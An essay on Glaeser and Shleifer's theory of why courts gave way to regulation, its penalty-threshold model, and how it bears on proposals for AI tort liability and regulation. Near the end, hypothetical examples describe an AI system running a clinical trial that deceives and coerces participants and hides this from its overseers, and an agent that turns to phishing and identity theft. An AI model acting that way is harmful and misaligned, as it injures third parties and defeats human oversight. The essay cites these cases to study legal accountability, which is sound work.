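# Glaeser and Shleifer's "The Rise of the Regulatory State" and the debate over AI liability

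## Why did the United States turn from lawsuits to regulation?

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001), by the Harvard economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, is about a change in how the United States controlled its businesses. Before 1900, Americans harmed by a company generally had to sue. Between 1887 and 1917, state and federal agencies took over much of this work from the courts by regulating railroad rates, inspecting meat and policing the sale of medicines. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the switch happened because large companies had become able to defeat the courts, and that it was efficient, meaning that society did better with regulators than with courts that no longer worked. The published version (2003) adds the option of combining lawsuits and regulation. Lawmakers today face a similar choice over AI, between making companies pay for harm after it happens and requiring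 precautions first.

### Liability and regulation

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which victims usually enforce by suing. If a landlord's boiler bursts and scalds a tenant, under strict liability he pays for the injury however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires, for example by skipping years of servicing. Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs. For example, a city may require a yearly boiler inspection and fine any landlord who misses one, even if nobody gets hurt.

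In the simplest economic model, strict liability and negligence both lead the landlord to take the right amount of care. As the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell explains in *liability for accidents* (2008), strict liability makes him bear the whole cost of an accident, so he services the boiler whenever that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Negligence has the same effect if the court requires that level of care, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying damages. Under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the landlord took.

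So why regulate at all? Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations that became a standard way of choosing:

- Who knows more about the risk. The landlord probably knows his own boiler better than the city does, which is a reason to leave the precautions to him and charge him for the damage. Where the regulator knows more, the argument runs the other way.
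- Whether the injurer can pay. People who cannot pay the damages they would owe are "judgment-proof", and the prospect of owing them does not fully deter.
- Whether the injurer can escape suit. If harm is hard to trace, or spread thinly over many people, there may never be a lawsuit.
- Administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator generally has to spend money more often.

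In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is often best, because a modest minimum standard makes up for the weakened threat of a lawsuit, and liability still pushes the riskiest parties to do more than the minimum.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that this kind of theory predicts the opposite of what happened. They pick out two arguments for regulation, Shavell's point about inability to pay and the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's point that a lawsuit has a fixed cost, which makes small claims not worth bringing. Firms grew enormously after the Civil War, so they could pay larger judgments, and the cases got bigger. On both arguments, the country should have moved towards more litigation and less regulation.

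This complaint is a good reason to look for another theory, but it doesn't refute Shavell's. Deterrence depends on a firm's assets relative to the harm it can do, and Shavell had already noted that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than it can pay for. The complaint also overlooks his point that those who cause harm may escape being sued. A customer poisoned by food from a distant factory plausibly had more trouble tracing the culprit than one who had bought it from a neighbour. If so, industrial growth would have strengthened Shavell's case for regulation.

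### How the courts failed

Glaeser and Shleifer instead attribute the shift to what they call the subversion of justice, which means escaping a penalty by wearing down, intimidating, influencing or bribing those who enforce the law. The term covers both legal and illegal means.

Some businessmen used illegal means to influence the courts and legislatures. Henry Demarest Lloyd's 1894 exposé, which Glaeser and Shleifer cite, describes how Standard Oil responded to attempts to win damages from it by bribing and intimidating witnesses, putting money and political pressure on judges and legislators, and stealing and destroying evidence. The journalist Ida Tarbell later corroborated the outline of his account. In the battle for the Erie railroad, Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired legislators and judges, and the judges issued injunctions on request. By the end, the two men were bidding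 almost openly for the votes of New York's lawmakers, and Gould outbid Vanderbilt and bought more of them.

The Standard Oil evidence comes largely from muckrakers, the campaigning journalists of the period, who were hardly neutral. The Erie case shows that judges could be bribed, but both sides in it were rich. The theory is mostly about unequal contests, such as a brakeman's widow suing a railroad, and the Erie case is weak evidence of how those turned out.

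Large corporations also had lawful advantages. They had better lawyers and more money to spend on a case, and they could delay a decision for years. They also influenced who became a judge, through the political machines that chose the candidates. Woodrow Wilson, campaigning for reform, thought this was the root of the trouble: "Selection is of more radical consequence than election." Glaeser and Shleifer write that the exact mechanism does not matter for their purposes, since in every case the company fails to pay for the harm. But it matters a lot for applying the argument to another period, because bribery may fade as a country becomes more orderly, while skilled lawyers and long delays remain available to whoever can afford them.

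*Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866) is hard to place in either group. New York's highest court held that a railroad that started a fire was liable for the house immediately next to it but not for the other homes that burned. Glaeser and Shleifer count the case among the failures of the courts, but they offer no evidence that anyone pressured the judges, who may have believed that the law should protect enterprise. The court's stated reason was that the railroad would otherwise face a liability "to meet which no private fortune could be adequate", which is very close to Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay.

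The best numbers concern deaths at work. Glaeser and Shleifer, citing the economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor, report that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% received nothing. The cited chapter, Fishback and Kantor's *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (2000), pools studies from the early 1900s and puts the average at 56% of a year's earnings (about seven months' pay) and the share of families who received nothing at about 43%. The future wages lost when a worker died were worth ten to twenty times his annual pay.

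The 43% share of families that received no payment is weak evidence of subversion, though it may be evidence that the law itself was harsh. A worker's family had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted a known risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim's own carelessness had contributed. Surveys of accident causes put the employer at fault in anywhere from 0.2% to 47.8% of cases. If the courts had applied the law exactly as written, at least half of the families would have received nothing, so Fishback and Kantor write that 43% "possibly might even be considered low".

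The size of the payments is better evidence, because families with good claims should have received close to their full loss. In three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than 1% of families got more than four years' earnings. Fishback and Kantor attribute this mainly to cost and delay. A final decision could take up to four years, and families needed money at once, so most cases ended in a settlement. Witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared for their jobs. Still, the law had some effect on what companies paid. At one Virginia coal company, the median payment for a death was about $200 higher when the company's own lawyers thought it was potentially liable. This evidence fits Glaeser and Shleifer's account fairly well where it concerns lawful advantages, since a slow and expensive system favoured whoever could wait, but it gives no support to their claims about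 bribery.

### What took the courts' place

The states began regulating first, through bodies such as the Massachusetts Railroad Commission. In 1887 the Interstate Commerce Act created a federal commission to regulate the railroads. Later laws gave the commission power to stop secret rebates to favoured shippers and, from 1906, to set rates. The Sherman Act of 1890 restricted the formation of trusts. Most of the growth in regulation came after 1900. In 1906, under pressure from the muckrakers, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act and a meat-inspection law. In 1914 the Clayton Act strengthened enforcement against monopolies.

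Some other reforms of these years also fit the theory. Progressives wanted voters to be able to remove judges, which made officials more answerable to the public, but they also wanted a professional civil service, which made officials less answerable. Wanting both makes sense if the aim was to make officials harder for business to control, though Glaeser and Shleifer point out that it is puzzling if the aim was simply more democracy.

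Lawsuits continued alongside regulation, however. The political scientist Sean Farhang (2011) notes that Congress has relied heavily on private suits to enforce federal law since the late 1880s, when the regulatory agencies arrived. The working paper's claim that regulation "replaced" litigation is therefore too strong. The published version describes a mixture of the two, which fits the period better.

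Workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work, comes closest to a clean replacement for lawsuits. Under the new laws, as Fishback describes them, an injured worker no longer had to show that the employer was at fault, and typically received weekly payments of up to two-thirds of the wage. Kantor and Fishback, in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*, report that forty-two of the forty-eight states adopted such a law within a decade. Most of these states gave disputes to a commission instead of a court. Death benefits were worth two to eight years' earnings, compared with roughly half a year's under the old system. Kantor and Fishback call workers' compensation a form of shared strict liability. It is not ex ante regulation in the strict sense, because the employer still pays after the harm and the law does not tell him which precautions to take. It is therefore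 better evidence that the courts were doing badly than that rules about precautions were the solution.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that poorer Americans used reform to redistribute money from richer ones. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that much of the urban elite supported the reforms, as did Republican presidents such as Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft. They add that a movement seeking redistribution had more direct methods available, and that the United States, unlike Western Europe, did not build a redistributive welfare state in these years.

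Evidence on wages supports their reply. According to a book review from the Independent Institute, Fishback and Kantor found that workers' compensation lowered wages by about 2.2% in coal and 1.6% in lumber, roughly what the system cost, so workers in those industries largely paid for their own benefits. In the heavily unionised building trades, wages fell by only about 0.3%, so employers there did bear a cost. The reply is less convincing for the railroads. Farmers and small businesses wanted protection from what railroads charged them, and when a regulator lowers a rate, money moves from the railroad to the shipper whatever else the rule achieves. Elite support for regulation doesn't rule out this transfer, since many shippers were well off.

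If regulation was the efficient answer to big firms, it should have come when firms became big, but Glaeser and Shleifer concede that it came several years late, possibly decades. They attribute the delay to politics. Too few voters felt the harm from big firms until more of them worked for corporations, lived in cities or shipped goods by rail, and elections after the Civil War had centered on the conflict between North and South. Cheap national magazines then gave the muckrakers an audience that local businesses could not cut off, and Roosevelt campaigned on the issue.

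Each of these is plausible, but together they leave the theory explaining only why regulation was useful, while voters, magazines and Roosevelt explain why it happened. Shleifer himself also co-wrote a competing account of the timing. In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) argue that a regulatory agency has a fixed cost, so places with larger populations are more likely to set one up. If so, regulation could have spread as the country grew even if nobody had subverted a court.

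The remaining rival explanation is that industry itself wanted regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires regulation and uses it to raise its profits, for instance by keeping out competitors. This is the best-known theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The historian Gabriel Kolko had made a similar case in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that railroad managers could not stop rate wars by private agreement and came to see federal regulation as a way out. The economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap later found that some producers backed the 1906 food and drug law to handicap their rivals, while reformers wanted food and medicine that people could trust.

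Glaeser and Shleifer answer that industry "vehemently opposed the new regulations", and that the pressure came from the public and populist politicians. This is wrong as a general claim, as one of their own examples, workers' compensation, shows. According to Kantor and Fishback, new state laws and court rulings had been stripping employers of their legal defences, accident risk was rising, and the price of liability insurance rose substantially. By 1910 many employers favoured workers' compensation. In December 1908, eleven Minnesota employers founded an association that argued the new scheme would pay injured workers quickly, avoid expensive litigation and keep employers' costs stable. Labour leaders and insurers mostly came to support such laws too, and Fishback thinks reformers mattered less than people often suppose.

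This reverses the order of events in Glaeser and Shleifer's story, because the employers turned to a fixed scheme when the courts had become more dangerous to them. The paper describes the same mechanism but places it at the end of the twentieth century, when huge jury awards led corporations to seek the protection of regulation. Workers' compensation was still not a case of capture in Stigler's sense, because most workers gained as well. So business support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is bad, and subversion of the courts was only one of several reasons for leaving them.

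A more basic objection applies no matter who wanted the reforms. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in *Public Choice*, argues against Shleifer that private interests can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general and the answer depends on how a particular institution works. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulators can be captured, but reply that this became a serious worry only later in the twentieth century, and that around 1900 people worried far more about corrupt and intimidated judges. They are probably right about what people worried about, but their paper offers much less evidence on how well the early agencies stood up to the firms they regulated. Its case that regulators were harder to subvert relies mainly on an argument about incentives. A fine for a missing precaution can be much smaller than the damages for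 a disaster, so a firm has less reason to fight it.

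## When does the model favour regulation over liability?

In their 2001 model, Glaeser and Shleifer formalise this argument about incentives. They calculate how large a penalty must be to make a firm take care, and then ask whether the firm would rather subvert justice than pay it.

### The smallest penalty that works

In the model, a firm can take a precaution that costs C per unit of its scale S, or SC in total. For most firms, the precaution lowers the probability of an accident from P1 to P2 and is worth its cost. For the rest, it does nothing, so they should skip it. How large must a penalty be to make a firm of the first kind take the precaution?

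- Under regulation, an inspector finds a missing precaution with probability p. If the fine is F, skipping costs the firm pF on average, and it takes the precaution when pF is more than SC. The fine must therefore exceed C/p per unit of scale.
- Under negligence, the firm pays only if it skipped the precaution and then had an accident, which happens with probability P1. Damages must exceed C/P1 per unit.
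- Under strict liability, the firm pays after every accident, even if it was careful. The precaution only lowers its chance of paying from P1 to P2, so damages must exceed C/(P1 − P2) per unit.

Strict liability always needs a larger penalty than negligence. Regulation needs the smallest penalty of the three only because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that p is greater than P1, meaning that an inspector is more likely to find a missing precaution than a careless firm is to have an accident. They have in mind simple rules, such as a requirement to fit safety equipment or print a warning label. An inspector can easily check whether a firm follows such rules, and workers or customers can report violations.

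In the model, firms can also subvert the law. A judge or regulator gains something from enforcing it, such as a better career or the satisfaction of honest work. A firm can escape punishment by making that person lose more than they would gain, for example through delay, intimidation or donations to political opponents. This costs the firm X. Since the firm would rather spend X than pay a larger penalty, X is in effect the largest penalty anyone can impose on it. A law can therefore work only if X/S, the cost of subversion per unit of scale, is above the threshold for that law. As a firm grows, X/S falls but the thresholds don't change.

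Suppose the precaution costs 1 per unit and cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an inspector finds a missing precaution half the time. The thresholds are then 2 for regulation (1/0.5), 10 for negligence (1/0.10) and 20 for strict liability (1/0.05). If X is 600 for every firm, the results are:

| Scale (S) | X/S | Laws that can make the firm take care |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | Strict liability, negligence, regulation |
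| 40 | 15 | Negligence, regulation |
| 100 | 6 | Regulation |
| 400 | 1.5 | None |

For the firm of scale 100, the precaution costs 100. A fine slightly above 200 is enough to make it comply, and the firm wouldn't spend 600 to escape a fine of that size. Damages for negligence would have to exceed 1,000 to make it comply, so after an accident the firm would spend 600 to escape them. With a 10% chance of an accident, its expected cost is only 60, less than the cost of the precaution, so it skips the precaution.

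A firm that subverts justice pays X/S per unit for the harm it does, so bigger firms pay less per unit. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that some of the trusts and railroad systems of the late nineteenth century may have grown partly to gain this advantage.

### What regulation wastes

Regulation has a cost that liability can avoid. Say an accident does harm of 30 per unit of scale, and 20% of firms get no benefit from the precaution and have a 2% chance of an accident whatever they do. The expected loss to society per unit, counting both harm and precautions, is:

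- 2.52 with no enforcement: 0.12 from the firms that the precaution cannot help, and 2.40 from the others.
- 2.32 under regulation: the same 0.12, then 1.20 from the others, plus 1.00 for precautions at every firm.
- 2.12 at the optimum, where only the firms that benefit take the precaution and spending on it falls to 0.80.

The regulator cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, so it makes all of them take the precaution and wastes 0.20 per unit. Strict liability avoids this waste because the precaution would not reduce the damages an unhelped firm expects to pay. Negligence also avoids it in this example. An unhelped firm has only a 2% chance of an accident, so it would rather risk paying damages than buy the precaution, as long as the damages are below 50 per unit. But if unhelped firms were more likely to have accidents than careless firms of the other kind, negligence would be as wasteful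 as regulation and would need larger penalties.

Regulation is better than doing nothing only when the harm, D, is large enough. If π is the share of unhelped firms, D must exceed C/((1 − π)(P1 − P2)), which is 25 here. If a third of firms were unhelped instead of a fifth, the threshold would rise to 30 and regulation would only break even. The formula leaves out the cost of inspections. Regulation gains just 0.20 per unit over no enforcement in this example, so it would be worse than no enforcement if inspections cost more than that.

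Regulation also fails at a large enough scale. Deterring the firm of scale 400 would take a fine of more than 800, but the firm would spend 600 to escape one. The inspector catches it half the time, so it spends 300 on average, less than the 400 that the precaution costs. Society then suffers all the accidents and loses a further 0.75 per unit to subversion, for a total of 3.27, which is worse than having no law.

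A small firm in a country with a very low X is in the same position, because only the ratio matters. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that countries with weak courts and weak officials should have fewer rules, even if their markets fail more often. Their example is the anti-monopoly commission that Russia set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. It could not stand up to the large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, and some of those firms paid bribes to be taken off the lists.

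### Why regulators are harder to subvert

Regulation can win in the model even if regulators are no more honest or better protected than judges. However, the law professor Jonathan Klick (2013), in *Shleifer's Failure*, a review of the book in which Shleifer reprinted the article, summarises the theory as saying that regulation is better if firms can subvert courts more cheaply than regulators. He asks why industrialists who could dominate the courts could not dominate the regulators too.

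In the 2001 version, X is the same for regulators and judges. Regulators do better only because the penalties they need are smaller and more certain. Glaeser and Shleifer believe that regulators also have stronger incentives, because they are rewarded for finding violations and judges are not, but they modelled that separately.

Klick's question still has some force, because the model compares one fine with one award of damages. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that although injured workers' individual claims were small, a firm that conceded one invited many more, so the real stakes were high. Similarly, a company that gets an agency to drop a safety rule saves the cost of the precaution every year, which may be worth far more than escaping a single fine.

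The timing of X is another weak point. Glaeser and Shleifer assume for simplicity that a firm pays X before any accident, as an investment in its power to fight. But then the firm should compare X with the cost of obeying the law, rather than with a penalty it may never face. The firm of scale 100 would not spend 600 to avoid a precaution that costs 100, so a negligence rule would work on it as well as regulation does. The thresholds make sense only if the firm pays X once it faces a penalty. That fits bribing a judge or dragging out a lawsuit better than getting friendly judges appointed.

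X also depends on who the opponent is. When both sides are rich, as in the battle for the Erie railroad, a judge can auction the decision, and the price rises with the stakes. Growth in scale therefore weakens the courts only when the two sides are unequal. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) also studies such contests, in a companion model where the wealthy and politically powerful subvert the courts.

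### Rare, heavy penalties

The model also counts against the economist Gary Becker's 1968 proposal that, when enforcement is expensive, the state should catch few offenders and punish them very heavily. By his reasoning, if inspectors find one violation in twenty instead of one in two, a fine ten times as large deters equally well, and the state saves most of the cost of inspection.

For the firm of scale 100, however, the fine has to rise from 200 to 2,000, and the firm will spend 600 to escape it. A 5% chance of spending 600 costs it only 30 on average, so it skips a precaution that costs 100. Economists had already explained why such penalties are rare by pointing to bankruptcy, risk aversion and fairness, and Glaeser and Shleifer add that offenders would subvert them. They considered calling their paper "The Denise Rich effect", after a donor to Bill Clinton's presidential library. Clinton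 pardoned her former husband, a fugitive financier. By their account, he had offered $100 million to settle the charges, but the Justice Department wanted him in prison, and the donation secured the pardon. This is only one anecdote, and the point about Becker rests on the arithmetic.

The same comparison of costs helps explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation, as Glaeser and Shleifer think corporations did when juries became generous in the late twentieth century. If the courts in the example can't be subverted and award the full harm of 30 per unit under strict liability, a careful firm pays 1 for the precaution and expects to pay another 1.5 in damages. Under regulation it pays only the 1, so it would prefer regulation if obeying the rules protects it from being sued. But the model doesn't allow for excessive awards, because its judges and regulators can err only by letting a firm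 off. It therefore doesn't prove that firms would seek regulation as shelter from generous juries, though this is a reasonable extension of the theory.

Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation of deregulation is less convincing. They suggest that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries from the 1970s because courts could by then handle many of the issues. But the airline and trucking reforms mainly removed controls on prices and on entry by new firms, and lawsuits over accidents were never a substitute for those controls.

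### Combining the two

In the 2001 paper, Glaeser and Shleifer compare strict liability, negligence, regulation and doing nothing. In the 2003 version, they model private litigation, regulation, a combination of the two, and doing nothing. They are also more cautious, writing that litigation "may be" more vulnerable to subversion than regulation, especially as firms grow.

In the 2001 example, combining regulation with negligence achieves the optimal social loss of 2.12 when firms are of scale 100, a scale at which negligence alone would fail and regulation alone would be wasteful. Each firm faces a regulatory fine of 120 and negligence damages of 450. Even together, these are below 600, so the firm has no reason to subvert either. If the precaution would help the firm, skipping it costs 60 in expected fines and 45 in expected damages. The total of 105 exceeds the precaution's cost of 100,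 so the firm takes it. A firm that the precaution would not help faces the same 60 in expected fines but only 9 in expected damages, so it skips the precaution and risks the penalties.

This resembles Shavell's older argument for using both regulation and liability, except that here regulation makes up for courts that firms can subvert. Liability can therefore be worth keeping even when it would fail on its own.

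### Objections to the model

Glaeser and Shleifer concede that they take X, the cost of subverting justice, as given, although laws can raise it. They therefore compare regulation with courts that are easy to subvert, rather than with courts that have been strengthened. In the example, raising X from 600 to just over 1,000 would make negligence work at a scale of 100 and cut the loss to 2.12, less than under regulation. Splitting the firm into two of scale 50 could also make negligence work, since each would have an X/S of 12 if X stayed at 600 for each. Glaeser and Shleifer see the Progressives' campaign against the trusts partly as an attempt to make justice harder to subvert, and they suggest that labour unions helped by giving workers comparable resources.

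More seriously, the model leaves out lobbying over the content of rules. Its firms can subvert only enforcement, and the rules are always sensible, whereas real companies lobby for weak rules or for rules that hurt their competitors. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that the possibility of regulatory capture, as Stigler described it, favours doing nothing.

Glaeser and Shleifer later took up the problem with three colleagues. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov et al., 2003) ranks four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives the state: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Each step towards more state power reduces the losses from "disorder", such as accidents, fraud and bribes paid to escape punishment. But it increases the losses from "dictatorship", which include harmful rules that officials create to collect bribes. The best choice is the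 one with the smallest total loss. This repairs the omission, but the framework is less precise than the earlier model because it gives no formula like C/p for finding where one strategy should replace another.

Competition might also discipline firms without much help from the law. In the 2001 model, a firm that faces no legal penalty loses nothing when it has an accident. If each accident cost it more than 20 per unit in lost customers or higher wages, it would take the precaution without any law, and it could not avoid that loss by bribing a judge. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, the critique in *Public Choice*, applies the idea of competition to institutions themselves. It argues that whether an institution is centralised, and whether others contest its power, matters more than whether it is a court, an agency or a private arrangement. The model partly supports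 this, since a firm may have to pay X ten times to subvert ten independent courts but needs to subvert a single national agency only once.

### Shleifer's later defence

Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, replies that competition does little for safety without working courts. A firm under pressure to cut prices saves money today by skipping precautions. If somebody gets hurt, it can fight the claim, settle cheaply with a victim who needs the money, or go bankrupt. The argument is most convincing for struggling firms. Shleifer accepts that well-established firms with access to capital probably gain more from precautions than they spend on them.

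A writer replying on the economics site Econlib asked why the regulator has to be the government. Underwriters' Laboratories, a private body, certifies electrical equipment, and about 600 organisations worldwide certify kosher food. A private body could do the same for workplace safety and charge employers for the certificate. This is a fair challenge to Shleifer because his main example is workplace safety, and workers can choose to avoid an uncertified employer. Private certification would do less for someone whose house is burned down by a passing train, since that person was never the railroad's customer.

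Shleifer also makes the theory much less dependent on corruption. He argues that the case for regulation rests on the failure of courts, which can happen even when everyone behaves honestly. Finding out what happened is expensive, and judges have weak incentives to work hard and are rarely experts in the subject of the case. They may also be biased, and uncertain facts leave room for bias. He cites a study of how California appeal courts interpreted standard arbitration clauses, which found that judges drew arbitrary distinctions, such as the size of the print. Regulation can help by replacing an open-ended argument about fault with a checklist. It need not replace lawsuits, because judges can use the checklist too.

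This version covers more cases, but it gives regulators less of an advantage. Shleifer grants that all the complaints about judges also apply to regulators. He thinks the dangers are greater when regulators write rules, and that industry may capture them far more than it could capture judges, who have no long-term relationships with firms. He still favours regulation, largely because the richest and best-governed countries have so much of it. As one reader of the Econlib post objected, rich countries may simply be able to afford inefficient regulation.

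The direct evidence is limited. Glaeser and Shleifer compare the securities markets of Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s, when both countries were about as rich as the United States had been in the Progressive Era. The Czech government left fraud largely to the courts, and its market collapsed. Poland adopted strict rules and an independent commission to enforce them, and its market grew quickly. The comparison supports the claim that regulators can succeed where courts fail, but it covers only two countries. It also doesn't show whether Poland succeeded because its penalties were small and certain, as the model requires, or because its regulators were more motivated than Czech judges.

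Klick cites evidence on the other side. One study suggests that generalist judges do better than expert regulators in antitrust disputes, where the complexity ought to favour expertise. Another found that traffic police are more likely to fine drivers from out of town, especially when budgets are tight, even though a speed limit is about as clear as a rule can be. Klick and Eric Helland found that in American insurance, state regulation and class actions over the same conduct tended to occur together. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 paper, in which one replaces the other, but compatible with the 2003 version, in which the two can be combined.

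## Who uses the argument in the debate over AI liability?

None of the works on AI discussed below appears to cite *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, though others may well do so. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026), for example, reviews theories of regulation across more than 200 notes without mentioning Glaeser and Shleifer. Some authors share part of Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, because they worry that AI companies have too much money, expertise or influence for ordinary lawsuits to work. Others argue that courts can handle AI and that big companies will capture the regulators. We can therefore only infer how any of them would answer Glaeser and Shleifer.

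### The same history, read differently

The work closest in subject is *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the *Washington University Law Review*. It criticises California's S.B. 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 that covered the most powerful AI models, and draws its lessons partly from two of the laws Glaeser and Shleifer discuss.

The note treats both laws mainly as warnings. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, manufacturers did not have to show that a product was safe before selling it. The government had to prove in court that an added ingredient might injure health, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not forbid false claims about whether a drug worked. This is awkward for Glaeser and Shleifer, because the early regulators still had to win in court, where a company that could wear down the court could defeat them too.

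The large meatpackers opposed federal inspection at first. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged trust in their products, they supported it on the condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. So Glaeser and Shleifer's claim that this industry fought regulation is right only about the early period.

The note's longest example is the steamboat, which Congress began to regulate half a century before the Interstate Commerce Act. A law of 1838 required inspections, but local judges chose the inspectors and the law did not define a safe boiler. A law of 1852 set detailed standards. The *Sultana* still exploded in 1865, with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, killing more than 1,700 people by one estimate. According to the note, corruption and lax, fragmented enforcement had kept the boat running. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service, and the law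 needed no further overhaul on that scale.

The note concludes from this that AI needs detailed rules and a central agency, which Glaeser and Shleifer would probably welcome. But a boiler standard is the kind of simple, checkable rule that their model supports, and for years it failed because the inspectors were weak. The steamboat case therefore supports regulation only where somebody enforces it, and it offers little evidence on whether lawsuits would have done better.

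### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

The main exchange about AI concerns tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat tort law as secondary to regulation, which they would choose if they could have only one. They argue that lawsuits can fill the gap until lawmakers pass meaningful rules for the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, and can then give companies a further reason to comply with them.

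Most of their reasons resemble Shavell's. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system. It is hard to claim damages for harms such as election interference, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. They also point out that damages deter only companies that expect to owe them. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its dangers, and a regulator can make it take precautions whatever it believes.

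Van der Merwe and colleagues tend to disagree with Glaeser and Shleifer about the power of defendants. They think courts may be harder to capture than an agency, since a company would have to influence many courts in different states. However, they accept that AI companies may be rich enough to do this, and that industries have long lobbied for "tort reform", laws that limit lawsuits. Tort reform is the more serious threat, because one statute can change the rule in every court in a state.

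They also differ about delay. Glaeser and Shleifer treat it as a tactic that rich defendants can use. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that a case can take years or even decades, but they add that the threat of a long lawsuit can make a company more careful. Both effects are plausible. Delay hurts whichever side can't afford to wait, which may be a family with medical bills or a young company trying to raise money while facing a large claim.

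The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly. AI developers create risks that other people bear, so the law should make the developers bear them. He prefers strict liability to negligence, partly because courts could apply it more easily in such a technical field. Under negligence, a company would also only have to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards it for discovering better ones.

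Liability is difficult to enforce after a catastrophe so large that the developer could never pay for it, or one that left no working courts to order payment. Weil would charge developers for such risks in advance, through punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $2 billion, and Weil would award each plaintiff a further $20 million.

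Weil concedes that courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and that they resist awards many times larger than the compensation, as here, where the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He also accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but replies that regulators must make the same kind of estimate before any system has failed. The proposal would not work if catastrophes came without near misses, or if companies could cheaply prevent the small harms while leaving the large risk in place.

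Glaeser and Shleifer's theory also suggests that the punitive damages would give the company more reason to fight the case, because they raise the amount it could lose about 200-fold, from $10 million in compensation to $2.01 billion. Suppose the company could escape any penalty by spending $500 million on lawyers, delay and lobbying. It would pay the $10 million but fight the $2.01 billion award, and so bear only about a quarter of the intended penalty.

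The awards might also have to be much larger than in the example, where every such deployment in effect ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion for companies to bear the full expected loss. Becker's rare, heavy penalties have the same problem.

Weil's best answer is probably his proposal for compulsory insurance. A developer would need a liability policy, or enough capital to insure itself, before it could deploy a potentially dangerous system. It would start paying for the risk at once, and a cautious insurer could influence deployment. The insurance requirement fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model well, because an inspector can easily check whether a company has a policy, so a modest fine should be enough to enforce the rule. Weil calls the proposal "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and ex ante regulation. But a premium reflects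 what the insurer expects to pay out, so if AI companies can defeat the courts, their insurance will be cheap and will deter little.

Weil has a stronger reply about regulation. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the regulator enforces a precaution that everyone already knows about. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) adds that regulators need some agreement about the risks before they can set rules, while liability doesn't, because it applies once somebody gets hurt and the damages grow with the harm.

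Weil would also make the courts easier for victims to use, and he helped design a Rhode Island bill that would do so. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, for example, and the agent turned to phishing and identity theft, the victims could recover from the developer without identifying a precaution it had neglected. They would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

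Glaeser and Shleifer leave out this option when they treat the cost of subversion as fixed. Weil assumes that courts will hold a powerful developer to account if the legislature first gives them clear rules, and he says outright that he is not relying on judges to invent them. His scheme therefore depends on lawmakers, whom AI companies can also lobby.

### Negligence and its limits

Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's opponents in that exchange, later wrote *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a longer defence of lawsuits that ends by calling for regulation. He argues that negligence is the best basis for liability over foundation models, the general-purpose systems that underlie products such as chatbots. He thinks stricter rules could discourage companies from releasing useful capabilities, since a company would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit goes to other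 people.

Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law in two ways. First, he would have courts widen the duty of care, which now covers purely economic and emotional injuries only in narrow circumstances. Without that change, a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no remedy, even if the developer's carelessness caused the malfunction. Second, he would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, even if the plaintiff had no other evidence.

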